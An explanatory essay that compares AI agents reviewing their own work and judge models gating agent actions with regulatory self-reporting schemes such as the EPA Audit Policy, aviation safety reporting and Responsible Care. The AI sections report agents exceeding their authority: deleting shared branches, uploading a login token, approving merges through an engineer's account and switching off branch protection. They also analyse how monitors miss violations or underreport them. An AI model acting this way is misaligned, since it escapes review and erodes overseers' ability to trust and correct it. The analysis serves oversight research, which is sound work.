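# When a System's Judgment of Its Own Conduct Can Serve as a Reliable Safety Check

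## What does it mean for a system to judge its own conduct?

A self-assessment is a judgment that a system or organisation makes about its own conduct and that others use as evidence. Factories, for example, report their own emissions, and banks grade the risk of their own loans. Regulators have relied on self-assessments for decades, and economists and legal scholars have studied when they work. Developers now similarly ask language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, whether an answer they have just written is correct or a command they are about to run is safe.

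A coding agent that reviews its own changes is a clear example of a system judging its own conduct. A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit a program without step-by-step instructions. When it finishes a change, it opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge the change into the shared code. Traditionally, a colleague of the change's author reads and approves the pull request. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that made human review optional. Over five months, the team had Codex, the company's coding agent, write about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex reviews its own changes, asks other agents for further reviews, revises until those agents have no more objections, and often merges the result itself.

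Estimates of how common this is vary by source. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 47% of 377 engineers and engineering leaders surveyed said their organisations rely on agents to review code that those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey. The rate in public records is lower. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (Selvanayagam and Ghaleb, 2026) identified 2.8 million agent-written pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and could detect an AI review on only 8.8% of them. But of those 248,641 reviewed pull requests, 208,145 had a reviewer from the same product as the author.

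### Four uses of a self-judgment

The mildest use is self-critique, in which a model checks its own output for errors before anyone relies on it, to inform the decision to revise or release it. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes this routine at Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reads the patch in a fresh context, meaning a new conversation without the history of how the patch was written. A critique that misses a fault leaves the draft no worse than before, but it does harm when someone later in the process is less careful because a critique took place.

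Mistakes in approving an action before it runs are more dangerous, because some actions can't be undone. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one agent that deleted shared branches of code after misreading an instruction, and another that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster. In auto mode, a classifier, here a second model, allows or blocks each risky command before it runs. Merging a patch is also an action, and companies disagree about who may approve it. Anthropic's code review product left approval to people when it launched, according to *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*. Since September 2026, GitHub has let its own agent's approval count toward the number a project requires, as *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced. On Wang's team, a classifier decides whether a change needs two human approvers,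 one or none.

A self-report is a statement a system makes to an overseer about what it has done, including any violation. The overseer uses it to decide whether to accept the work, undo it or investigate. In Lopopolo's project, Codex records a video of a bug, fixes the bug, and records a second video of the repaired application. Such evidence is more useful than an assurance alone because the overseer can check it. Self-reports matter most when no such record exists and the overseer has little other information.

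Developers can also give any of these jobs to another copy of the model or to a closely related one. A language model that scores or approves outputs, its own or another's, is called a judge model. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) states that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks. An organisation can reasonably do without a human reviewer if the second verdict counts as a second opinion, but otherwise it has only consulted the same source twice.

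### How good is a check?

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of which break a rule, and a judge model either flags or passes each one.

| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violation | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Acceptable action | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

The judge is right 92 times out of 100 but misses most of the violations. Its miss rate, the share of real violations it fails to flag, is 7 in 10, or 70%. Its false-positive rate, the share of acceptable conduct it wrongly flags, is 1 in 90, or about 1%. Its accuracy is high because the 89 acceptable actions it correctly passes far outnumber the seven violations it misses. A judge that passed everything unread would be right 90 times out of 100, and if only one action in a thousand broke a rule, it would be right 99.9% of the time. For this reason, *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately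 assesses imbalanced datasets* rejects plain accuracy as a measure where the cases of interest are rare.

Many judges give a score, say from 0 to 10 for risk, and someone else picks the threshold for blocking. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises a judge without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that the judge scores a randomly drawn violation as worse than a randomly drawn acceptable action, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect judge gets 1. The table allows 10 × 90 = 900 such pairs. The judge orders 3 × 89 = 267 of them correctly, reverses 7 and ties on 626, so its AUROC is (267 + 313) / 900, or 0.64. This describes the judge much more fairly than its 92% accuracy does. But a high AUROC does not guarantee a low miss rate, because a judge can rank every violation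 above every acceptable action and still block no violations if the threshold is too high.

Anthropic's figures for auto mode show how reducing false positives can increase misses. A quick first filter blocked 8.5% of ordinary commands and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. A second stage, which reconsiders whatever the filter flags, cut false positives to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The dangerous set held only 52 real actions, so 17% is about nine commands, and the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's counterpart approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. That rate alone doesn't measure safety, because a judge that approved everything would score 100%. Its performance on synthetic cases in which an agent went beyond what the user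 wanted is more informative. It denied 90.3% of these, a miss rate of just under 10%.

### Unable or unwilling

A judge may pass a violation because it cannot detect it, or because it has a reason, or a trained tendency, not to report what it could detect. The overseer receives the same clean verdict in both cases, but the remedies have little in common. More information or skill helps a judge that cannot detect the violation, but more skill does not make a judge report what it is withholding, and might make it better at withholding it.

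A system may be unable to spot problems, as OpenAI's code reviewer illustrates. Trębacz and colleagues found that a model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could search the whole codebase and run the code than when it saw only the patch. On a set of known bugs, the reviewer also caught a larger share of those in human-written code than of those in code from Codex. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to check. The same gap would appear if the writer and reviewer tended to miss the same bugs, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

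A system can also recognise that an action is dangerous without recognising that it is wrong. In most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly recognised a destructive command but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For instance, when a user said "clean up the PR", the classifier took this as permission to overwrite the shared history of the code.

Unwillingness, which here means any tendency to report less than the system can detect, has a different source. OpenAI optimises its main agent to complete the user's task, and Trębacz and colleagues argue that this creates pressure to treat an approval step as another obstacle, so they assigned approval to a separate agent. Experiments can distinguish unwillingness from inability. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that judging in a fresh context separated working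 patches from broken ones almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99), while judging in the same reply that produced the patch did worse (0.89). The model need not have been lying for this to happen. A good test for unwillingness is the one Khullar and colleagues used, which keeps the judge's ability fixed and changes only the context in which it judges.

### What independence consists of

The independence of a check depends on at least four things: who chooses the judge, what the judge is rewarded for, what it can see, and whether it tends to make the same errors as the system it judges. People tend to call a check either independent or not, but it can be independent in some of these ways and not in others.

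A judge is a weak safeguard if the party it judges can appoint or disable it, however accurate it is. GitHub ships Copilot with its ability to approve changes switched off, and a customer's administrators turn it on and choose which files it covers, so the organisation that wants the code merged also appoints the reviewer. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a more extreme case at a London startup where Manji leads engineering. Changes there needed approval from an account other than the author's, but agents worked through people's accounts. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main code, excluding those by automated update bots, had a valid approval. But 71 of them rested only on an approval that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Some of those approvals relayed Manji's decision and others were the agent's own, and Manji kept no record of which was which. The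 same account could also change the protection settings, and in the days before 3 October agents had switched enforcement off around individual merges.

Rewards shape a judge even when nobody intends any leniency. OpenAI wanted its code reviewer to raise a finding only when the expected benefit exceeded the cost of the interruption, and Trębacz and colleagues write the value of a finding as

P(correct) × C_saved − C_verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm

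where P is a probability and each C is a cost. Put in some invented numbers. If a real bug costs 20 minutes, checking a comment costs 5 and a false alarm wastes another 5, the sum is positive only when the reviewer is more than 40% sure. A bug it thinks 35% likely goes unmentioned. Trębacz and colleagues accept this openly, on the ground that engineers bypass a noisy tool, and they want the checkers used in training to be over-sensitive instead. Still, silence from a reviewer tuned this way means that it found nothing worth an interruption, which is a weaker claim than that the code is sound.

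A judge probably benefits from the facts of a case and suffers from the author's account of them, which would explain two findings that seem to conflict. The code reviewer improved with more access. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages and tool results from the transcript before the auto mode classifier reads it, so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier, and found that putting them back made the classifier worse at catching overreach. But the facts are not always easy to separate from the account. Without tool results, the classifier cannot tell whether an agent looked up a job number or made it up.

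How much a second judge helps depends on whether it misses the same violations as the first. If two judges each miss 20% of violations and their misses are unrelated, only 4% get past both. If they miss the same violations, 20% get past both and the second judge adds nothing. Correlated errors, the tendency of two judges to be wrong on the same cases, are the obvious worry when both are copies of one model. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb's counts of AI reviewers do not show how often both judges are copies of one model, because they classify by product, and a single product may run several models.

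None of this makes an outsider a good judge by default. For Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission prompt with a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time once they had clicked through 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers shared no training with the agent and so, on paper, had the more independent eye. They had mostly stopped reading. (The study is also a company's assessment of its own product, although the vendor recorded the testers' choices.)

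### The vocabulary of regulation

These problems arose in regulation long before they arose in software. Self-regulation means rules and checks that firms or an industry association set and apply to themselves. Ogus (1997), in *Self-Regulation*, describes a range from private codes without legal force to rules that a government minister approves. Supporters argue that insiders know the trade, so they can write and police rules more cheaply than a ministry can. Critics object that insiders will write the rules for their own benefit. Ogus quotes John Kay's remark that under self-regulation "regulatory capture is there from the outset", where capture means that a regulator serves the industry it oversees.

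In meta-regulation, a state regulator requires organisations to run their own controls and oversees those controls instead of each act. This approach is also called "regulation of self-regulation" (Coglianese, 2020, *Regulatory Abdication in Practice*). In a third-party audit, an outside examiner tests an organisation's conduct or records against a standard. In an audited self-assessment, the organisation reports on itself, knowing that an independent party will check a sample of what it reports.

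Real arrangements mix these forms. Manji's startup was preparing for SOC 2, an outside audit of how a company controls its systems and protects its clients' data. The standard requires controlled changes but does not require a second human to read them. The startup chose its approval records as the evidence, and an auditor who checked only that each merge had an approval from a second account would have passed all 263 merges.

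Most of the theory behind these arrangements is based on incentives. A firm reports honestly when a lie costs it more than the truth. A language model pays no fines and keeps no profits, and the nearest thing it has to an incentive is what its training rewarded. During training, developers score a model's outputs and adjust the model so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A model that scored well for finished tasks may tend to declare tasks finished. But training rewards differ from fines in an important way. A fine influences a manager who expects it, whereas a training reward has already changed the model before it acts, and the model may not need to expect anything.

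Experiments are needed to determine whether findings about firms carry over to models. If they do, how readily a model admits its faults should change when training changes the penalty for admitting them, even if its ability to detect them stays constant. If its misses depend only on how hard the faults are to detect, the findings about firms offer little help, and developers would do better to work on judges that know more.

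## When does it pay to report one's own violations?

A firm that has broken a rule can report itself and pay a known penalty, or say nothing and hope nobody investigates. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) worked out when reporting is cheaper for the firm and what a regulator gains by making it cheaper.

### The condition for reporting

Let s be the full sanction for a violation that the regulator discovers, and p the chance that the regulator examines a firm that has reported nothing. Assume for now that an examination always reveals the truth. A violator that stays silent pays s with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, so silence costs it p × s on average. A violator that confesses pays a reduced sanction, r, for certain, and the regulator leaves it alone after that. If the violator cares only about its average cost, it reports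 when

r ≤ p × s

Suppose that s is 100 and p is 0.2. Silence then costs 20 on average, and reporting pays as long as r is no more than 20. (A violator that dislikes risk would accept somewhat more than 20 to be rid of the chance of losing 100.)

An 80% discount for confessing is this large only because the violator has an 80% chance of getting away with it. The discount should shrink as detection becomes more likely, from a large reduction for someone who confesses before the police have any evidence to a small one for someone who confesses when the case is nearly complete. Kaplow and Shavell thought that actual reductions were often too small, remaining modest even where punishment was well short of certain.

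The discount also affects the earlier decision whether to break the rule at all. Call the firm's gain from the violation b. Without self-reporting, the firm violates if b is at least p × s, which is 20 here. With self-reporting, it can choose the cheaper of two ways to pay, so it violates if b is at least the smaller of r and p × s. Take three firms that would gain 5, 15 and 25 from a violation:

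| Sanction for confessing (r) | Firms that violate | Do the violators report? |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | the one that gains 25 | No |
| 20 | the one that gains 25 | Yes |
| 10 | those that gain 15 and 25 | Yes |
| 0 | all three | Yes |

At r = 20, the same firm still violates, but now it reports. At r = 0 (full amnesty), every violator reports and no firm has a reason to refrain from violating. Amnesty would look like the best policy in the table if we counted only confessions, although it produces the most violations. Developers who reward a language model for confessing have to watch for the same effect.

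### What the regulator gains

Imagine 1,000 firms, of which 100 violate. A regulator that examines a random fifth of them, or 200 firms, catches about 20 violators. If it instead sets r at 20, all 100 violators report themselves, and it has to examine only a fifth of the remaining 900, or 180 firms. It collects about the same total in fines, carries out 20 fewer examinations and learns of five times as many violations.

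That knowledge is worth more when the damage can be repaired. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, added clean-up to the theory. A firm that stays silent pays for a costly clean-up only if the regulator catches it, whereas a firm that reports cleans up whenever that is worth doing. In the example, reporting could raise the number of cleaned-up sites from 20 to 100.

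Processing reports also costs money. Malik (1993), who analysed self-reporting by polluters independently of Kaplow and Shavell, pointed out that a regulator may audit less often with self-reporting but have to punish more often. Kaplow and Shavell compare the two costs. Suppose the regulator would otherwise examine 20% of violators, an examination costs 10 and collecting a payment costs 1. Each confession then saves an average of 2 in examinations and adds 0.8 in collection costs, because the regulator now also collects from the 80% of violators it would have missed. If collecting a payment costs 5, the added collection cost is 4 and the scheme loses money. This is one reason nobody asks drivers to report illegal left turns.

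If the scheme works perfectly, the 180 examinations that remain find no violations, because every guilty firm has already confessed. But if a regulator short of money cancelled them as a waste, p would fall to zero, firms would risk no penalty by staying silent, and the confessions would stop.

Kaplow and Shavell also consider violations of different seriousness, where a firm might confess to a minor violation to hide a major one. In their solution, the regulator examines firms that report nothing most often, firms that confess to minor violations somewhat less often, and firms that confess to the worst violation not at all. Suppose the penalty for confessing is 20 for a major violation and 5 for a minor one, and a liar who is caught pays 100 in total. The regulator then has to examine 20% of the firms that report nothing and about 16% of those that confess to the minor violation. At that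 rate, a firm hiding a major violation behind a minor confession pays 5 for certain and has a 16% chance of paying another 95. Its average penalty is about 20, the same as for confessing to the major violation, so it gains nothing by lying.

### Where the condition fails

If p is close to zero, almost no discount is large enough to make confessing worthwhile. At p = 0.001 and s = 100, a violator who stays silent pays 0.1 on average, so confessing is worse if its penalty is any higher than that. The usual remedy is to raise the fine. *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) shows that a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance of detection deters as well as a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance, and costs less to enforce. But at p = 0.001, the fine would have to be 20,000 to bring the average penalty for silence back to 20. A fine can't take more than the violator has, and at p = 0 no fine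 works.

Each violator's decision also depends on its own p. Regulators usually set one discount for everyone, but some firms know their violations are hard to find. Suppose half the violators face a 5% chance of detection and the other half 35%, so the average is still 20%. With r at 20, the hard-to-catch firms stay silent because their expected penalty is only 5. The easy-to-catch firms confess, which cuts their expected penalty from 35 to 20 and gives them less reason to obey the rule. The regulator therefore hears mostly about violations it had a fair chance of finding anyway.

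Inspectors make mistakes too. If examinations miss half of real violations, a silent violator's chance of being caught is 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1, and r has to fall to 10 before anyone reports, unless the regulator doubles the number of examinations. The miss rate of the outside check therefore limits how much honest self-reporting the regulator can expect. Wrongful findings also weaken deterrence, because a firm gains less from obeying the rule if it may be punished anyway.

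A firm cannot report a violation it doesn't know about. Kaplow and Shavell mention a firm that is unaware that a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. The inequality also shows that it may not pay such a firm to find out. Suppose a firm thinks there is an even chance that it is unknowingly breaking some rule. If it never checks, it expects to pay 0.5 × 20 = 10. If it audits itself and confesses whatever it finds at r = 20, it also expects to pay 10, plus the cost of the audit. Unless fixing the problem early has some other benefit, the firm does better by not auditing. Cutting r to 10 lowers the expected payment to 5, which makes an audit worthwhile if it costs less than 5, but also makes deliberate violations cheaper.

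Finally, the condition generally requires a larger penalty for lying than for confessing. If a firm that falsely reports a clean record pays only r when caught, the same as if it had confessed, then s equals r and the inequality becomes r ≤ p × r, which holds only if detection is certain or confessing carries no penalty. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, a liar who is caught pays the largest penalty available, and a firm that told the truth pays nothing beyond r.

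The r in the inequality also has to include everything a violator loses by confessing, and a regulator controls only part of that. In March 2026 the US Justice Department adopted its first department-wide policy under which a company that discloses its own crimes can avoid prosecution, according to McDermott's *What healthcare entities should know before self-disclosing*. For companies that qualify, this brings the part of r that comes from prosecution close to zero. Andrews, Lew and colleagues (2026), who wrote a guide to such decisions, still describe disclosure as a complex judgment that depends on the facts of each case. r would also include lawyers' fees, lawsuits by victims and lost customers, which a prosecutor cannot waive.

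### The EPA's Audit Policy

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered a version of this bargain since 1995. Its Audit Policy reduces or waives penalties for organisations that find their own violations, disclose them promptly, correct them and prevent them from recurring. Toffel and Short (2008) set out the terms in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*. A facility must disclose a violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it and usually has to correct it within 60. The disclosure doesn't count if the agency would probably have found the violation anyway. The policy also excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm. For the full reduction, the facility must have found the violation through a systematic audit or compliance programme, which gives firms a reason to look for violations.

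EPA can still recover whatever money a firm saved by breaking the rule. This partly solves the amnesty problem, since a firm that plans to violate and then confess has to give back its gain. It also affects which firms confess. If r roughly equals the firm's gain and staying silent costs 20 on average, a firm that gained 5 by accident will report, but a firm that gained 50 on purpose will keep quiet.

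Nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. Some violations were paperwork failures, such as not reporting toxic emissions or mislabelling hazardous materials. Others were more direct, such as shipping hazardous waste to unauthorised sites or failing to install required pollution controls.

The theory predicts that firms will disclose more when they think they are more likely to be caught, and most of the evidence supports this. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose if regulators had recently taken enforcement measures against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. In terms of the inequality, a higher p and a lower r both led to more reports. *Should you turn yourself in?* (2007), a study of hazardous waste enforcement, also found more disclosure among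 facilities that regulators inspected frequently. But Stretesky, in *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, compared disclosing firms with others and found no evidence that inspections and enforcement actions raised the odds of disclosure. Past inspections are only a rough proxy for p, because a firm that has just been inspected may expect another visit or may think its turn has passed.

It is harder to tell whether disclosers then behave better, because they may have differed from other facilities to begin with. To account for this, Toffel and Short tried to match each discloser covered by the Clean Air Act with non-disclosing facilities in the same industry that had exactly the same number of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. This gave them 19,986 facilities, 688 of which had disclosed. They followed each facility from two years before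 the disclosure to five years after, and compared how the two groups changed.

They measured conduct by the number of toxic releases outside normal operations, such as those from a ruptured tank, because routine audits should catch the faulty equipment and poor training behind such accidents. After disclosure, the expected number of these releases fell by 20% relative to the matched facilities, or about 0.35 fewer a year against an earlier average of 1.7. The odds of having any such release in a year fell by 43%.

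The average combined different results for two groups of facilities. Disclosing facilities with no recorded violations or enforcement actions in the year of disclosure or the two years before it had 23% fewer abnormal releases than similar facilities that did not disclose. Disclosing facilities with worse records had 7% fewer, and chance could easily produce a reduction that small. Toffel and Short therefore concluded that a disclosure can predict good conduct, but only when the regulator considers it alongside the facility's past record. Their conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence that the two groups differ is weaker than the evidence for the average. If both groups had responded equally, a gap this large would still appear about 6% of the time.

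The study's figures on toxic releases also come from the facilities' own reports to EPA, so it partly uses one self-report to test another. A facility could appear to improve by reporting less. It could also appear to get worse after it starts to audit itself properly, because it should then notice more of its leaks. Matching facilities on past inspections and violations cannot rule out that those that disclosed had better managers or had already decided to clean up. That may not matter to a regulator who only wants to know which facilities to trust, since disclosure can be a useful sign of good management without having caused it. But it matters a great deal to anyone who hopes to improve bad facilities by persuading them to disclose.

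In a later version of the paper, Toffel and Short (2011) again found that disclosers, on average, improved their legal compliance and environmental performance.

Facilities that disclosed violations received 17% fewer inspections than their matches, although EPA had not promised to inspect them less. Toffel and Short found this reduction only among facilities with clean records, which received 23% fewer inspections. They detected no reduction for facilities with poor records. In the hazardous waste study, disclosers were also less likely to be inspected, but those with good records benefited less than those with poor ones. The two studies cover different kinds of pollution and different periods, which may explain the contrast. Waste facilities with good records may also have been inspected so rarely that there was little room for a reduction.

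Individual officials didn't agree on what a disclosure meant, either. One EPA inspector told Toffel and Short that it would make her less suspicious of a firm. Another said a firm that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others. A former EPA lawyer said the agency tended to treat disclosures as a "red flag". Kaplow and Shavell's advice on minor confessions supports some of that caution. So does a recommendation by EPA's inspector general, reported by the National Law Review, that the agency adopt national guidance for screening online disclosures and start measuring how well the system works.

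Inspection relief also has to stay limited because it can weaken the incentive to report later violations. A firm that expects fewer inspections after disclosing has an extra reason to disclose, which effectively lowers r, but it also faces a lower p for its next violation. If the relief is large enough, the firm could stop reporting honestly after its first report.

### Immunity for pilots

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System encourages pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and others to report unsafe events, including mistakes of their own that inspectors would seldom see. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can fine pilots and suspend their licences, funds the system, but the reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding reports to a public database, and federal rules bar the FAA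 from using the reports for enforcement unless they concern accidents or crimes.

If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, a pilot who filed a report within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, though the finding of a violation can still go on record. This immunity applies only if the violation was inadvertent, did not involve a crime or an accident, and did not follow another violation in the previous five years.

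A firm that reports to EPA gives up its chance of going unnoticed, but a pilot who reports to NASA gives up almost nothing, because the report doesn't tell the FAA who made the mistake. The pilot also gains protection in case the FAA finds out. Kaplow and Shavell's r is therefore little more than the time it takes to fill in a form. This is close to full amnesty, but it probably weakens deterrence less than it would in a factory, because deliberate violations get no protection and pilots have strong reasons of their own to avoid accidents.

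It is hard to say how well the system works overall. Toffel and Short cite a 2004 finding by the US General Accounting Office, the federal auditor, that the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme to evaluate the system, which began in 1975.

The reports cannot settle the matter because they do not give a rate of violations. Suppose the system receives 500 reports of aircraft at the wrong altitude one year and 700 the next. Pilots may have made more errors or become more willing to report them, or several people may have described the same event. Pilots who suspect that a controller noticed their error have more to gain from the insurance, so the reports probably over-represent errors that somebody else saw. Nobody knows how many errors went unreported, so 700 reports could be most of the total or a small fraction of it. The reports are good evidence that a particular kind of error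 happens and of how it comes about. Measuring how often it happens would require checking a sample of flights chosen regardless of whether anyone had reported a problem.

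## Does industry self-regulation work without outside enforcement?

A firm that reports its own violations to EPA answers to an agency that can inspect its plants and fine it. A trade association has weaker tools. It can embarrass or expel a member, and antitrust law often limits how far competitors may go in punishing one another. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code of conduct, is a good test of whether self-regulation can work with these weaker tools, because researchers can compare the US firms that signed up with those that did not.

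### A promise after Bhopal

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies launched Responsible Care the next year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main US trade body, adopted it in October 1989. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. No company could solve this problem alone, because people who lived more than a few miles from a plant did not distinguish between chemical companies.

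Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, which consisted of ten principles and six codes. The codes covered pollution, process safety (the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks), workers' health, emergency planning, distribution and customers' use of products. They listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but each firm could decide how much to reduce, so a scheme to save office paper could count.

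Each firm assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result and sent it to the association. No outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote.

### Why a firm might join and do nothing

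Free riding means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it. Suppose an industry has 100 equal firms. Cleaning up costs a firm 10 and improves the industry's reputation, a benefit worth 50 that all the firms share equally. A firm that cleans up therefore pays 10 and gets back 0.5. If every firm cleaned up, each would pay 10 and receive 50, but each would do better still by leaving it to the other 99. If one firm instead had 30% of the industry's sales, it might get back 15 of the 50, and would clean up even if nobody else did. King and Lenox expected large firms such as DuPont to join for this reason.

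Adverse selection is the tendency of a scheme to attract the members its organizers least want. A badge that firms can get without inspection helps most those with something to hide, since it offers some protection from campaigners, courts and regulators. A clean firm gains less, because the badge makes it look the same as its dirty competitors.

Defenders of self-regulation reply that managers respond to more than formal penalties. Executives can shame a laggard at industry meetings, firms can adopt new norms, and engineers can learn from each other how to cut waste. The US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, in *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), cites an analysis that credits Responsible Care's success more to this kind of peer pressure than to the threat of expulsion. If the defenders are right, Responsible Care members should have cleaned up faster than non-members.

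### Who joined, and how fast they improved

King and Lenox tested this using 1987–1996 data on 3,606 chemical facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. Membership rose from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 in 1996, and members owned about a third of the facilities. The emissions figures came from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database in which plants report to EPA how much of each listed chemical they release.

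A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox added up each plant's releases as

E = Σ (w × pounds released)

where w is a toxicity weight for each chemical. They took w as 1 divided by the size of spill that triggers an emergency report. That threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit that year. A plant's relative emissions are the gap between its actual and its predicted figure, and a firm's score is an average over its plants.

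Larger firms, better-known firms and firms that concentrated on chemicals were more likely to be members, as the free-riding argument predicts. Dirtier firms were also more likely to be members. An average firm had an estimated 3% chance of membership in 1990. The chance was about 5% for an otherwise average firm with relative emissions one standard deviation higher, and about 9% for an otherwise average firm in sectors one standard deviation dirtier. Membership therefore depended more on a firm's line of business than on how badly it ran its plants.

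This is weaker evidence of adverse selection than it looks, because most members did not choose the programme. In data Gamper-Rabindran and Finger later assembled for *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, 89% of participating plants belonged to firms that had joined the trade association before it adopted Responsible Care. King and Lenox found no rush of dirty firms into the programme after 1990 and no exodus of clean ones. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully.

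The results on improvement are worse for the programme. After 1990, members reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference was 0.045 points a year on a scale whose standard deviation across firms was 0.8. In absolute terms, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. The decline sped up after the programme began, but mostly because of non-members, whose yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, compared with about 2 for members.

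King and Lenox then compared each firm with itself, which removes fixed differences between firms that join and firms that don't. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. This comparison can only draw on firms that joined or left after 1990, and there were few of them. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme slowed its members' improvement, and more confident that it had not sped it up.

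Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to solve the selection problem another way. They looked for circumstances that make a firm more likely to join but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant under study. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, for instance, membership then costs the whole company less, including its plant in Louisiana, where that pressure does not apply. They also used whether a firm belonged to the trade association before 1990, which is less convincing because old members may differ from other firms in ways that affect pollution. Their statistical checks found no sign of such differences, but they acknowledge that no such check can rule them out.

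Their sample covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the main estimate, membership raised toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by about 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 2% fall to a 12% rise. Some variants gave a rise of 7% to 9%, more than the average plant's annual decline of 6%. The programme significantly reduced pollution at only about 1% of participating plants. When they later enlarged the sample to 3,278 plants, the estimated rise was 15.9% for total pollution and 15.1% for pollution relative to plant size. The estimate for pollution relative to plant size is imprecise, since it went from 5% to 15% between versions, but none of the average effects was a reduction.

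Gamper-Rabindran and Finger suggest that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution because firms may treat joining a voluntary program as a substitute for acting, or because regulators may watch members less closely. Something like the second happened with coal ash, the toxic residue of coal-fired power stations. According to the Deepwater Horizon commission, EPA held back from regulating it after electric utilities offered their own voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash.

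Responsible Care may also have done more good than a comparison of members with non-members suggests. If it led campaigners to target firms outside the programme, or spread cleaner technology to them, those firms would have improved because of it, and the programme would look less effective in the comparison.

### Harms that fall on the firm itself

The same two researchers found a very different result for industrial accidents. Across 2,963 plants over the same years, they estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents per 100 plants a year, a reduction of 69%. A simpler method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave an estimate of 0.66 per 100. Even the smaller estimate implied savings of $180 million a year.

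The size of the effect is uncertain, as the two methods' estimates differ by a factor of more than four. The method with the larger estimate also gave a reduction of 5.75 per 100 plants for accidents involving process safety or breaches of the codes, which is more than its reduction for all accidents together. Either other kinds of accidents increased or one of the figures is well off. Still, both methods show fewer accidents under the programme, even though it appears not to have reduced pollution.

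Part of the explanation may be that firms are best at preventing the harms they bear themselves. An explosion destroys the firm's equipment, injures its workers, stops production and brings lawsuits, while routine emissions mostly harm the neighbours. But a firm has these reasons to prevent explosions whether or not it joins the programme, so the programme must have added something, most likely knowledge. Sharing good practice helps firms that want to behave well but don't know how, and does little for firms that are unwilling. For example, a manager who already wants to avoid a runaway reaction can use a code written by people who have seen one, but a pollution code doesn't give a manager who is unwilling to spend money on a scrubber a financial reason to buy it.

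Two other explanations fit the same facts. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that because the programme was a response to Bhopal, managers may have put the safety codes first. Outsiders also notice accidents more easily than a gradual change in emissions, so shame may do more to prevent accidents than to reduce emissions.

BP's record shows that self-regulation can fail even when a company bears the cost of its own accidents. In 2009 BP reported that injuries and spills had fallen by about 75% in a decade, but in the middle of that decade an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 people. The US Chemical Safety Board found that managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as the rate of injuries, and neglected process safety, the prevention of major accidents such as explosions. An explosion would be very expensive for the company, but a manager who cut maintenance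 saw the savings immediately and would probably never see an explosion. Self-regulation seems to work best where the people who make a decision also suffer the harm it causes, and soon enough to affect what they decide.

If language models behave similarly, an agent trained to finish coding tasks should be better at catching a bug that makes its own task fail than a security hole that only a later user would discover.

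### When promises stick

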